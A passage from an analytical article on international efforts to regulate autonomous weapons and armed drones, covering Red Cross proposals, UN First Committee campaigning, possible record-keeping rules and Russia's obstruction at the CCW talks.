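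The Red Cross has proposed stricter limits since 2021. It wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to places where there are no civilians. A drone looking for propane tanks in a city would break both limits. Prosecutors would not need to establish what the crew knew about this petrol station, because programming the drone to attack such an object would already break the rule. The limits would also rule out autonomous attacks on vans and pick-up trucks, so both armies in Ukraine would find them hard to accept.

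All of this assumes that Russia would join the treaty and obey it, but nothing it has done in the talks or on the battlefield suggests that it would.

### Rules for all armed drones

In October 2026, campaigners at the General Assembly's First Committee separately called for international rules on all armed drones, whether a pilot or software chooses the target. This effort seems to be at a much earlier stage than the Geneva talks, which at least have an agreed set of elements. The website that published *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026), a review of that month's arms meetings in New York, lists armed drones and killer robots as separate issues.

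Such rules would at least apply to Kherson, Gaza, Sudan and Haiti, where people chose the victims. But it is hard to decide what they should contain. Attacking civilians is already illegal, and a total ban is not feasible when Russia and Ukraine each plan to use millions of small drones a year. More modest rules could require armies to keep the video and flight records of every strike, investigate attacks on ambulances and buses, and identify which unit flew a drone. They could also require sellers of armed drones to stop supplying buyers who attack markets. The records would be especially useful to prosecutors, who can rarely tell which pilot flew a drone.

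An army that attacks civilians on purpose would be unlikely to hand over its records. Rules like these would have more influence on armies that kill civilians through carelessness and on governments that supply drones to others.

The CCW is unlikely to produce rules on armed drones. In September Russia told the preparatory meeting that members should discuss a new subject there only if it already had consensus support, and it used this argument to reject a proposal to consider explosive weapons in towns and cities. The same objection would apply to armed drones. The First Committee does not require consensus, but it can only make recommendations.
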